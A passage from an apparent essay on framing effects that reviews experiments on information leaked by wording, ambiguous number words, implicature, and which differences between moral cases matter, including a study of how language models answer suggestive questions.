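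Leong's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (2020), includes two experiments on what a speaker's choice of wording reveals, first published in 2017 with McKenzie, Sher and Müller-Trede. One experiment described a basketball player as having "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. A group of raters judged him more valuable to a team after reading "made", which is the familiar framing effect.

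A group of estimators read the same descriptions but had to say what percentage of shots a typical player makes. They tended to give lower figures after reading "made", and a lower figure implies that the player described is better by comparison. The experimenters then paired each estimator with a recipient, who read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, saw the estimator's figure for a typical player, and rated the player's value.

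Recipients never saw a one-sided description, but they rated the player more highly if their figure came from an estimator who had read "made". The difference was similar to the one among the raters. Inferences about typical players are therefore enough to produce a framing effect, though the experiment does not show that they are the only cause when people read the one-sided descriptions themselves.

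The second experiment tested people who should have less to infer from the wording. Participants who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect of "made" and "missed", presumably because they already knew what counts as good shooting. The wording of a medical treatment's survival rate affected them as much as everyone else, so more careful reading does not explain the difference. The experimenters did not assign basketball knowledge at random, but there is no obvious reason why basketball fans would find the word "made" less pleasant.

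### When nobody chose the wording

If people respond to wording because it carries information, uninformative wording should not affect them. Leong tested this with 439 students who imagined recruiting for a basketball team. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen how to phrase a player's record, and others read that a computer had chosen at random. Like the coin in the worked example, the computer chose the wording by chance, so the wording should have had no effect. But students rated the player more highly after "made" in both conditions, and the size of the effect did not differ detectably.

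In two further experiments, a friend read from a package of ground beef with a torn label. In some versions, the tear hid one of the two descriptions, so the friend could read out only "85% lean" or only "15% fat". Having little choice of wording should have weakened the signal, but the framing effect did not shrink. In another version, the friend used the description that the tear had hidden, which should have strengthened the signal, but the effect did not grow.

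Leong suggests that the inference is fast and mostly unconscious, so explicit knowledge about the speaker does not affect it. Sher and McKenzie had earlier compared it to reading a face. Someone may know that a friend's faint smile comes from a nervous disorder and still have the impression that she is happy. This is plausible, but the account based on pleasant associations predicts the same results for the computer and the torn labels, since "lean" is an equally pleasant word no matter who or what chooses it.

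Leong then replaced the imagined speaker with a real one. In each of 73 pairs of students, the speaker saw two cups and sent a message describing one of them by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other. For 16 rounds, both players earned a point when the listener guessed correctly. For the next 16, the speaker earned a point only when the listener was wrong.

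| | Interests aligned | Interests opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" when the described cup was the fuller one | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" when it was the emptier one | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after a "full" message | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after an "empty" message | 33% | 50% |

Speakers stopped leaking information once doing so would lose them points, and listeners stopped responding to the wording. But the competitive rounds always came second, and players saw after every round whether the guess was right. Listeners may have learned from experience that the messages were useless, without thinking about the speaker's motives.

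In a smaller follow-up, Leong ran the cooperative game again but asked listeners how the hidden cup compared with the described one, reversing the original question. Pairs were then just as likely to settle on the opposite code, in which a "full" message meant that the described cup was the emptier of the two. Each pattern accounted for 40 per cent of responses. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording in the main game may therefore have come from matching the word in the message to the word in the answer.

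In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) provide broader evidence from six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. They studied equivalent descriptions, such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, and tried to make the wording less informative in two ways. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording reduced the framing effect only occasionally, mainly when the same people saw both versions. Making the speaker a competitor instead of a collaborator reduced it consistently, including when separate groups saw the two versions.

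Associations alone don't easily explain this, because "winning" is just as pleasant a word when a competitor says it. The finding also makes Leong's result with the cups more credible. But Ghasemi and colleagues report that the framing effect shrank without disappearing, so associations could still account for part of it. People seem much better at discounting wording when the speaker wants to mislead them than when the speaker had no say in it, perhaps because they encounter the first situation more often.

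Defaults show a similar pattern. Leong cites a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player set a default for another. The other player accepted the default 90 per cent of the time when the two had the same interests and 58 per cent when their interests conflicted.

### Errors and mistakes

In 1987 the psychologist David Funder distinguished errors from mistakes. An error departs from a normative standard in a task an experimenter has constructed, while a mistake happens in ordinary life and has consequences. A habit that produces errors in a laboratory may still help people avoid mistakes outside it.

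Funder illustrates this with visual illusions. McKenzie and colleagues use a drawing of two tables whose tops have the same dimensions on the page, although one looks longer and narrower. The drawing contains cues that normally indicate depth, so the visual system treats the tabletop as extending into the distance, which would probably be right for real tables. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a man who lost his sight at three and regained it through surgery 40 years later. He does not experience the illusion, but he has difficulty interpreting the three-dimensional world and makes many mistakes as a result.

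Like the drawing, framing experiments present misleading evidence. The experimenter assigns the wording at random, so it reveals nothing about the treatment or the player. Participants usually have no way of knowing this and respond as they would to a doctor or a fellow recruiter. McKenzie and colleagues go further than Funder and argue that a typical framing effect is not even an error. Someone who draws a reasonable inference from misleading evidence has a false belief but has not reasoned badly.

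Sher and McKenzie's defence does not cover the students who knew that a computer had picked the wording. By their standard, those descriptions were information equivalent, so responding to the difference was an error. The same habit would seldom mislead people outside laboratories, since they rarely hear sentences that a computer has selected at random. Listeners who ignored wording would avoid this error but miss what doctors and colleagues tell them indirectly.

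### Speakers who mislead or do not know

Wording can also be uninformative in ordinary life, as in advertising. Suppose every butcher labels beef "85% lean", whether it is leaner or fattier than the competition. The wording is then equally likely in both cases, as it was with the coin, so a shopper can infer nothing from it. A shopper who still thinks better of the beef because of the label, and pays more for it, has made a mistake in Funder's sense.

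Speakers can exploit the habit deliberately. In a preliminary experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave participants the disease problem with every outcome spelled out, then told some to persuade a listener to choose the sure programme and others to argue for the gamble. Those arguing for the sure programme were more likely to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved. They could anticipate how listeners would react. Sher and McKenzie caution that the instruction to persuade was heavy-handed and may not reflect how people normally choose their words.

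An honest speaker's wording can also reveal an unfounded belief. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math". The sentence states equality but makes boys the standard, and reversing the order makes girls the standard. In their first experiment, 597 adults in the United States read a short report about a study that had found equal results. The report made its comparisons in one order or the other, and participants then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled at mathematics.

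Participants tended to choose whichever sex the report had used as the standard. Holmes and colleagues also measured how well each person could infer a speaker's beliefs from this kind of sentence, using invented groups called Balurians and Arigans. People who chose the standard group in the main task had answered 80 per cent of these questions correctly, and those who chose the other group 70 per cent. This supports the view that people's inferences about the speaker's beliefs cause the effect.

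But the better inference led to a worse conclusion, because the report said that girls and boys had performed equally well, and a writer's unstated assumption about which sex sets the standard is not evidence against that finding. The question offered no option for equality, although participants could express it by reporting no confidence in their choice.

Some participants may have noticed the hint and rejected it. About 70 per cent named one of the comparisons as the part of the report that had most influenced them. Of these, 51 per cent chose boys when boys were the standard and 29 per cent when girls were, compared with 77 and 35 per cent of everyone else. Recognising the influence of the comparisons reduced the effect when they involved a stereotype, but not in a second experiment that used groups without a reputation for mathematics, such as Montanans and Wyomingites. Holmes and colleagues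 infer that people can understand what a wording implies without accepting it.

A speaker's choice of wording justifies a change of judgment only if the speaker knows something the listener does not and the listener has reason to trust what the wording reveals. Someone judging a man should be slower to condemn him after hearing "he broke two of his ten promises" from his rival than after hearing it from his friend.

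### The limits of leakage in the disease problem

Most of this evidence concerns attribute framing. Risky-choice framing is harder to explain this way, because each version of the disease problem uses the same kind of wording for both programmes. If a speaker's positive wording signals a recommendation, it signals one for both the sure programme and the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues say that a defender of leakage would have to show why the shared wording favours one programme over the other, and they know of no study that has established this.

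Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers' wording reveals their preferences by letting people choose how to describe the programmes. Participants read complete descriptions of both, said which they preferred, and then filled in sentences explaining the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member could therefore learn something about a speaker's preference from the speaker's description of the sure programme.

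This does not carry over to the original problem. Whichever programme they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms, as a one-third chance that 600 people would be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 would die. They did not naturally use the one-sided wording of Tversky and Kahneman's versions, so their descriptions cannot show what that wording would reveal about a speaker who used it. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage matters here.

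Even if the wording clearly revealed the speaker's preference, that might not justify switching choices. In the medical example, the doctor's wording helped the patient infer a fact they lacked, the survival rate of the standard treatment. The disease problem already gives the exact consequences of both programmes, so a student who inferred that the speaker favoured the gamble would learn nothing more about how many people were likely to live or die. The student would have reason to follow the speaker only if they trusted the speaker's judgment about risking lives more than their own.

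## When equivalent-looking wordings differ in meaning

The first premise of the argument for description invariance is that both descriptions concern the same options. In the disease problem, this is true only if readers take the numbers as exact. If the students did not read them that way, the two groups were choosing between different programmes, and both majorities may have chosen sensibly.

### What a speaker implies

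People often communicate more than their sentences literally state. The philosopher Paul Grice called this additional meaning conversational implicature. Listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. On Grice's account, cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs, say what they believe to be true, keep to the point and express themselves clearly.

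Suppose one witness says "Paul insulted Mark and Mark hit him", and another says "Mark hit Paul and Paul insulted him". Both report the same two events, and in standard logic the order of statements joined by "and" makes no difference. But cooperative speakers normally describe events in the order they happened, so a listener will conclude from the first sentence that Paul provoked Mark, and from the second that Mark struck first. Someone who blames Mark more after the second sentence is therefore judging a different sequence of events.

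Either witness could add "though not in that order" without contradiction, so the order of events is not part of the literal meaning. But each witness still means to convey that order, which makes it an implicature. Leaked information is different because a speaker need not intend to convey it. A witness who knows that Mark struck first but mentions the insult first has misled the listener. A gloomy doctor who says "15% die" out of habit has not told the patient that the treatment is poor, even if the patient can infer the doctor's opinion. Leakage is a problem for the argument's second premise, about what the wording reveals, while an implicature can undermine the first by changing what the description is about.

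The same sentence can convey a speaker's opinion intentionally or reveal it unintentionally. Claus (2019), in *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle*, describes a proposal by Holleman and Pander Maat that framing effects arise from implicatures about the conclusion a speaker wants the listener to draw. A teacher who reports an exam's pass rate instead of its failure rate may want the listener to conclude that the exam was easy. If the teacher thinks the exam was easy but doesn't mean to say so, the wording still reveals that opinion.

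### "At least" 200 people

Number words often set a minimum. If a man promises to bring two friends to help with a move and brings three, he has kept his promise. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read the disease problem this way, taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400.

| Sure programme | Survivors if the number is exact | Survivors if the number is a minimum |
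|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 200 | 200 to 600 |
| "400 people will die" | 200 | 0 to 200 |

The gamble is not ambiguous in the same way. Its description gives both possible outcomes and their probabilities, and each outcome accounts for all 600 people, so the expected number of survivors stays at 200.

Suppose a reader expects the sure programme to save 30 people beyond the 200 mentioned. That makes 230 survivors, more than the gamble's average of 200. If the same reader sees the other version and expects 30 deaths beyond the 400 mentioned, the sure programme saves only 170, fewer than the gamble's average. A reader who wants as many survivors as possible would therefore choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did. If the numbers are exact, both programmes save 200 people on average, so even a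 slight suspicion that the numbers are minimums would decide this reader's choice.

This makes the choices reasonable given the interpretation, but the interpretation could be a mistake. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, argues that the framing effect is fully rational only if "200" means "at least 200" in this context. On one theory of number words, "at least 200" is always the literal meaning, and listeners reach "exactly 200" by implicature. They reason that a cooperative speaker who knew more people would be saved would have given a larger number, so they infer that no more than 200 will be saved.

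That inference works only if the speaker knows the full outcome. The disease problem gives its figures as estimates, and its description of the sure programme leaves out 400 of the 600 people, while its description of the gamble covers everyone. A reader might therefore conclude that nobody knows what will happen to the other 400. But readers are also told to assume that the estimates are "exact", which favours the exact reading. Fisher also discusses theories on which number words have two senses, or have no definite sense until the context supplies one. Fisher finds that each theory could justify the "at least" reading, but that none yet does.

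Even if a student had no good reason to read "200" as "at least 200," the mistake would be one of comprehension, which is different from valuing the same 200 lives in two incompatible ways.

### Adding the word "exactly"

If the "at least" reading causes the framing effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect. Mandel tested this in two experiments. In the second, participants read about 600 people stranded in a war-torn region. Different groups saw "exactly", "at least" or nothing before the number in the sure plan. Fisher reports that the framing effect was large with "at least", medium-sized with the bare number and not statistically significant with "exactly".

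Simmons and Nelson (2013) report in *Exactly* that, with the bare number, 58 per cent chose the sure plan when they read about people being saved and 26 per cent when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but each group contained only about 38 people, so the 16-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. The result is compatible with no framing effect and with one as large as the original. The reduction was not statistically significant either.

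When Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group, they found a strong framing effect even though the wording included "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. Among 250 of his students, 63 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25 per cent chose to let 400 die for certain. Chick, Reyna and Corbin also found a framing effect in 2016 when they used Mandel's wording and added instructions and questions meant to ensure that participants read the numbers as exact.

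Mandel replied to Simmons and Nelson that their results did not differ significantly from his, and that their participants had barely responded to the difference between "exactly" and "at least". The participants may have read carelessly, in which case adding "exactly" may not have led them to interpret the number as exact. But the reply also creates a difficulty for Mandel's own account, because if people choose the same way whether a plan saves exactly 200 or at least 200, the possibility of further survivors does not explain their choices.

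In the third experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. Claus reports that 64 per cent said "at least", and that only this group showed the usual framing effect. However, the question came immediately after the choice, so some people may have picked the interpretation that best justified their choice. Participants also had no way to say that they took a round number as approximate.

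Claus therefore began an experiment that put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about how people had read the number, and added "approximately" as a possible answer. In the preliminary results, 79 per cent said they had read the number as exact, 12 per cent as approximate and 6 per cent as a minimum. The framing effect also appeared among those who reported the exact reading and so, by their own account, had understood the two versions as the same programme.

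The "at least" reading is even less plausible for many money gambles. Someone offered a choice between a sure $200 and a gamble would not normally expect the sure option to pay $300, because whoever makes the offer sets the amount. A framing effect with a fixed cash offer would need some other explanation.

### Describing the whole outcome

Both versions of the disease problem describe the sure programme incompletely. One omits the 400 people who will not be saved, and the other omits the 200 who will not die. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect vanished when he stated both halves, and several later experiments had the same result. When the text says that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, readers do not have to guess anyone's fate.

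A larger experiment has since found that the effect becomes smaller but does not disappear. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 US adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The quantities differed between scenarios, but the table illustrates the wording with those from the disease problem. The description of the gamble was complete in all three comparisons.

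| What the sure option's description included | Chose the gamble, "saved" version | Chose the gamble, "die" version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / 400 die | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved / 200 do not die and 400 die | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | 35.2% | 25.5% |

Completing the description reduced the usual gap from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9. The "at least" reading cannot explain the remaining gap, because the complete descriptions already accounted for everyone. DeKay notes that the earlier experiments typically had fewer than 100 participants reading complete descriptions, so they may have missed an effect of this size by chance.

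The framing effect reverses in the last row, as Kühberger had also found. Mandel's account predicts this, because if at least 400 people will not be saved, the outcome could be worse than stated, and if at least 200 will not die, it could be better.

A rival explanation predicts the same reversal without any difference in meaning. On this view, people prefer an option described only by a good outcome to one described by both good and bad outcomes, and they prefer the mixed description to one that mentions only a bad outcome. They therefore choose "200 people will be saved" over the gamble, but choose the gamble over "400 people will die." DeKay shows that a simple version of the "at least" account makes the same predictions as this one for all 18 combinations of descriptions in the experiment. Completing a description removes both the ambiguity and the one-sidedness, so we can't tell from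 the improvement which of them was responsible. Readers may have been comparing different options because of the ambiguity, or they may have understood the options correctly and responded to the one-sided presentation.

Leaving out half of the gamble's description influenced choices nearly twice as much as leaving out half of the sure option's. This counts against the "at least" account, because Mandel had found that people were less likely to read numbers as minimums in incomplete descriptions of gambles. DeKay gets the best overall fit by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". With both halves stated, the sure option then still sounds fairly good in the "saved" version and fairly bad in the "die" version. The investment scenario also showed a framing effect,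 though an investor could treat a forecast return as a minimum more easily than a fixed cash offer.

Information elsewhere in a story can also change what a sentence means. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) removed the framing effect by explaining why the outcomes were linked. The only cure came from a scarce substance, and there was enough for just 200 people. This may have worked because readers could now see that saving 200 meant losing the other 400. Mandel suggested instead that the shortage made "200 will be saved" mean at most 200, while "400 will die" still meant at least 400, so the sure option became equally unattractive in both versions. In a small follow-up that Fisher describes, participants tended to choose these "at most" and "at least" interpretations over the exact ones.

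### The "It's good that" test

Two sentences can state the same facts and still not be interchangeable in a moral judgment. In *Goodness*, Geurts imagines a plane crash in which 200 of the 600 passengers survived and 400 died. "200 people survived" and "400 people died" are equivalent here. But "It's good that 200 people survived" is an ordinary thing to say, while "It's good that 400 people died" is monstrous, and the two judgments seem to contradict each other.

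Geurts explains the contradiction by what each speaker implies about other possible outcomes. Calling it good that 200 passengers survived suggests that, in the speaker's view, more survivors are never worse. Calling it good that 400 died suggests that more deaths are sometimes better, and so that more survivors are sometimes worse, which contradicts the first view. Replacing the numbers with "more than 200 survived" and "fewer than 400 died" removes the contradiction, because calling either outcome good then suggests that more survivors would be better.

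This explanation does not depend on the "at least" reading, since the crash has an exact death toll. Both sentences describe the same facts, but "good" directs attention to a scale of survivors in one and a scale of deaths in the other. Claus tested the account's predictions in two experiments with phrases such as "more than" and "fewer than", and reports preliminary support for it as an explanation of framing effects.

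The example matters for tests that put the redescribed outcome inside the moral question. A respondent can consistently agree that it is good that 200 people survived a crash and deny that it is good that 400 died in the same crash. A tester could avoid this problem by asking the same question after each description, such as whether the pilot acted wrongly.

### Assumptions inside questions

A question can also change the facts a respondent takes as given. Suppose a case says only that Leo hoped Maya would drive him to the airport, and that she did not. The question "Was it wrong of Maya not to drive Leo?" adds no facts to the case, but "Was it wrong of Maya to break her promise to drive Leo?" presupposes, without asserting, that she made a promise. Answering "no" does not reject this assumption, since "It wasn't wrong of her to break her promise" still implies that there was a promise.

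A language model that excuses Maya under the first question and condemns her under the second may therefore hold a coherent view about promises. Its mistake would be accepting the second question's assumption that there was a promise. It would do better to point out that the case includes no promise.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to assumptions and suggestions in questions about law, medicine and finance, and in instructions to a simulated household robot. In one legal case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain but does not know which office to name. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts, not consumer law. The models then answered variants such as "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Some variants added a reason, such as the person's dissatisfaction with a shop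 that had closed.

The nine models tested answered 55 to 62 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording was neutral, 70 to 90 per cent when it suggested the right answer, and 48 to 62 per cent when it suggested a wrong one. Adding a misleading reason to an otherwise neutral question lowered accuracy much less than naming the wrong answer in the question. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, scored 78 per cent with the misleading reason and 29 per cent with the wrong answer named.

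Few of these variants contain a presupposition in the strict sense. "Is this a consumer question?" leaves both answers open, although it may hint at what the person asking believes. Some variants also change the question. In one, the model must say whether a case about courts is a courts question "based on" the person's dissatisfaction with the shop. The expected answer is "no", because dissatisfaction is a bad reason for the classification, but a model could reasonably answer "yes" because the classification is right. A bare "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean either that the statement is wrong or that the case is indeed not about courts.

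These ambiguities matter most for the strictest score, which gives credit for a case only if the model answers every variant correctly. No model did this for any case on the yes-or-no questions. But each case had about 63 such variants on average, and a model with a 95 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, and independent errors, would get them all right in only 4 per cent of cases. The models' accuracy on individual yes-or-no questions was much lower, at 52 to 61 per cent, and guessing would give about 50.

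Kim and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest current systems, and required immediate answers of a few words. A model allowed to reason first could question an assumption before answering. Within each model family, larger models were generally more consistent when the question suggested a wrong answer.

A tester also cannot assume that a model draws the same implications from a sentence as a person does. *Generics in science communication* found that laypeople, scientists and large language models interpret scientific conclusions differently. Overall, conclusions in the general present tense, such as "the drug reduces pain", seemed to apply more widely than conclusions in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Two versions of a moral case that human readers find equivalent may therefore differ in meaning for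 the model being tested.

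## Which differences between cases are morally relevant

Fisher's refined version of description invariance allows someone to evaluate the same thing in two ways only if the differences they believe exist would justify it. Fisher grants that people may disagree about which differences justify this, and avoids the problem by choosing clear examples. Researchers who test moral consistency cannot always avoid it, because many of their perturbations change the facts of a case.

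Morally relevant facts are sometimes easy to identify. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that anyone who comes across an injured person in the street recognises at once that the injury matters, and disregards the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes. Explaining in general what makes a feature relevant is much harder.

### Treating like cases alike

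Philosophers often begin with supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. R. M. Hare used the example of St Francis in 1952. If we call St Francis a good man, we cannot consistently deny that another man who behaved exactly as he did in exactly the same circumstances would also be good.

We can rarely use supervenience to show that someone is inconsistent, because no two real cases are exactly alike. Hare also defended a more useful requirement, universalizability. Anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must accept the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, no matter which individuals are involved. In his 1963 example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. If B thinks he ought to have A imprisoned for not paying, he must accept that C ought to do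 the same to him, because the fact that he is B is not a morally relevant difference.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) applies the same idea to experiments. Her example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Someone who thinks it wrong to pull the lever is committed to thinking it is still wrong when a narrator with a Scottish accent tells the story.

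Universalizability requires people to judge relevantly similar cases alike, but it doesn't determine which differences are relevant. Anna, who excused a man's lie to his wife when he told it on a Tuesday, can satisfy universalizability by excusing every lie told on a Tuesday, including lies told to her. Hare allowed moral principles to be as detailed as anyone likes, provided they don't mention particular individuals. He relied on people's unwillingness to accept a bad principle when they imagined being on the receiving end of it. That may restrain B, who does not want to go to prison, but Anna may not mind being lied to on Tuesdays. To fault her, a tester has to add the premise that the day of the week makes no moral difference.

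### Broome on when outcomes differ

Decision theory has the same difficulty. The philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity.

Maurice explains that mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. He therefore distinguishes staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. This gives him four outcomes instead of three, and he can rank them from best to worst without a circle: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then the mountains, then home instead of the mountains.

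Fisher notes that theorists use the same device to defend people who seem to break the rule that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but not when it holds one. The guest isn't being inconsistent if taking the last apple is rude.

But anyone can make such distinctions. A student who gave both popular answers to the disease problem could say that letting 400 people die is a different outcome when described in terms of deaths. If any difference could make one outcome count as two, no pattern of choices would be inconsistent.

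Broome's solution is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice may be a good reason for a preference, but a change of wording that adds no information is not. The tester must therefore judge what it is rational to care about before checking consistency. Broome used this point against the view, associated with David Hume, that a set of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but a single preference can't be irrational. He argued that if no single preference can be irrational, a requirement of consistency rules nothing out.

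Someone who wants to keep that view could let choosers decide for themselves which differences matter. A tester who did so would have to judge Anna consistent, as long as she was sincere.

Even with Broome's restriction, a clever defender can usually find a respectable difference between two cases after the fact. A tester can guard against this by deciding in advance which differences count, and by checking whether a respondent's explanation also fits their choices in other cases. If Maurice really stays away from home to avoid cowardice, he should also be reluctant to stay at home when the alternative is white-water rafting. If he isn't, his appeal to cowardice looks like an excuse.

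### Reasons that depend on the rest of the case

Jonathan Dancy argues that holism about reasons makes it impossible to draw up a definitive list of morally relevant features. On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

In one of Dancy's examples, he has borrowed a book from a friend, which would normally be a reason to give it back. Then he learns that the friend stole it from the library. Dancy thinks he now has no reason at all to return it to the friend, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one to take it to the library.

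Generalists, who believe that morality consists of principles, reply that Dancy has not stated the reason fully. They say the full reason for returning a book is that one borrowed it from somebody entitled to lend it, and that this counts in favour of returning it whenever it is true. Dancy would say that the lender's right to the book is a condition that allows the borrowing to be a reason, but is not part of that reason. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2006 that even if Dancy is right, there can still be moral principles, because a principle can list the conditions under which a feature counts.

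A tester does not have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that a simple feature such as "he borrowed it" can stop mattering morally when the rest of the case changes. The tester must therefore check whether a perturbation is relevant in every vignette that contains it. Automated rewriting makes this difficult. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added their sentence about unusually warm weather to many different quarrels. Warm weather is irrelevant to a quarrel about a cup of tea, but it matters in one about a dog left in a parked car.

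### Killing and letting die

The philosopher Philippa Foot describes two cases in which a rescuer can save five people from drowning. In the first, saving them means leaving one other person to drown elsewhere. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over one person trapped on the road. Saving the five leaves one person dead in both cases, so a tester who thinks only the number of deaths matters will expect the same verdict on both.

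*Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* (Dreisbach, 2012) discusses the work of Warren Quinn, who judged that the rescuer may save the five in the first case but not in the second. Quinn took such verdicts as support for the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Some evidence suggests that wording causes verdicts like Quinn's. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another had to die. Half the participants read a version worded in terms of killing, and half read one worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers. According to Demaree-Cotton, people were more willing to approve of pulling the lever in the trolley problem when they read that it would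 save the five than when they read that it would kill the one.

That experiment changed the words for a single act, whereas Foot's two cases involve different acts. Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, argues that the same psychology explains people's judgments in both. She uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. As Dreisbach reconstructs the argument, the phrase "fail to save" makes people assume from the start that someone will die, so leaving the one to drown is a missed gain. The person on the road starts out alive, so killing that person is a loss. Because people give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, killing seems worse than letting die.

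If Horowitz is right, Quinn's verdicts are no evidence for a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. According to Dreisbach, she concludes that Quinn was wrong to think he was making a moral judgment at all. Horowitz admits that the comparison works only if people value the outcomes of separate problems on a common scale, which she doubts they generally do.

The effect also seems too small for her explanation to work. In a 1992 study of money gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If this held for lives, killing one person would count as −2.25 and saving five as roughly +5, so we would expect most people to approve of driving over the one. The weight on losses would have to be about twice as large to produce Quinn's verdict. In Dreisbach's reconstruction, too, prospect theory ranks killing one to save five above refraining.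 The theory may explain why people hesitate more in the second case, but not why Quinn thinks the driver must not go on.

Kamm (1998) took up the dispute in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, asking whether results like Kahneman and Tversky's bear on the validity of a moral theory. One reason to doubt that they do in this case is that the distinction between losses and missed gains doesn't match the distinction between harming and not aiding. If a current sweeps away a healthy swimmer and a man on the beach doesn't throw his rope, the swimmer loses a life that was secure a minute earlier, but the man has only failed to aid. If he cuts a rope that someone else has thrown, he takes away a drowning person's chance of a gain, but most people would say he has harmed them.

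Dreisbach reverses Horowitz's argument and suggests that concern about doing harm may explain the answers to the disease problem. The problem doesn't include details of how its two programmes "to combat the disease" work. Students who read about lives saved might imagine a proven vaccine with only enough doses for 200 people and an untested one with enough for everybody. Choosing the untested vaccine would then endanger 200 people who could have been safe.

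The blog post *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017) summarises a later article by Dreisbach and Guevara, which suggests that the other version, "400 people will die", may imply that the programme itself kills them. Someone especially opposed to causing certain deaths could then reasonably prefer the gamble. The blogger objects that people would surely still gamble if the story said "400 will die of the disease". A commenter replies that "if the programme is adopted, 400 people will die of the disease" still sounds as if the programme causes the deaths, and the blogger and commenter agree on "there will still be 400 people who die". An experiment could compare these wordings. The causal reading is only a conjecture until someone shows that readers adopt it and that removing it changes their choices.

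van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, objects that Horowitz misunderstands how people use their first reactions in moral thinking. Many moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as adjusting principles and judgments to one another in the light of argument and theory. A philosopher who uses it does not simply record a reaction to the driver. The philosopher also asks whether the difference between doing and allowing harm still seems to matter after comparing many cases and considering possible principles. Learning that a reaction depends on a reference point gives the philosopher another fact to consider, and it may turn out that the reference point matters morally too. Taking away what somebody already has may really be worse than failing to provide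 it.

Whether a psychological explanation discredits a moral distinction therefore depends on what the explanation is. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgments by changing people's views about who caused an outcome and who intended it. If so, people condemn the driver more because they see him as causing a death, which is a morally relevant consideration. Kumar and Campbell, whom Butterfill quotes in *Lecture 06*, a handout on moral psychology, say that experiments can count against a moral distinction by showing that the cause of people's different responses does not justify them. Psychologists can discover the cause, but deciding whether it justifies the responses requires a moral argument.

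Experts are also easily influenced by framing and order, which weakens the defence based on reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on trolley cases and a version of the disease problem, and found framing and order effects as large as those among other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or when the experimenters imposed a delay and encouraged participants to think of other ways to describe the case. A few minutes' thought during an experiment is much less than reflective equilibrium requires, but the philosophers who claimed expertise had presumably spent years on these questions.

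Seeing two cases side by side can also change which feature people treat as more important. In the six studies of *Moral preference reversals*, with 719 participants, people who judged each case separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When people judged the two cases together, the order reversed. The number of lives saved may be easier to appreciate when there is another number to compare it with. Neither method is obviously the right way to find out whether directness matters.

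### Whether moral intuitions are reliable

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong drew a broader conclusion from experiments like these. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, which can be put as follows:

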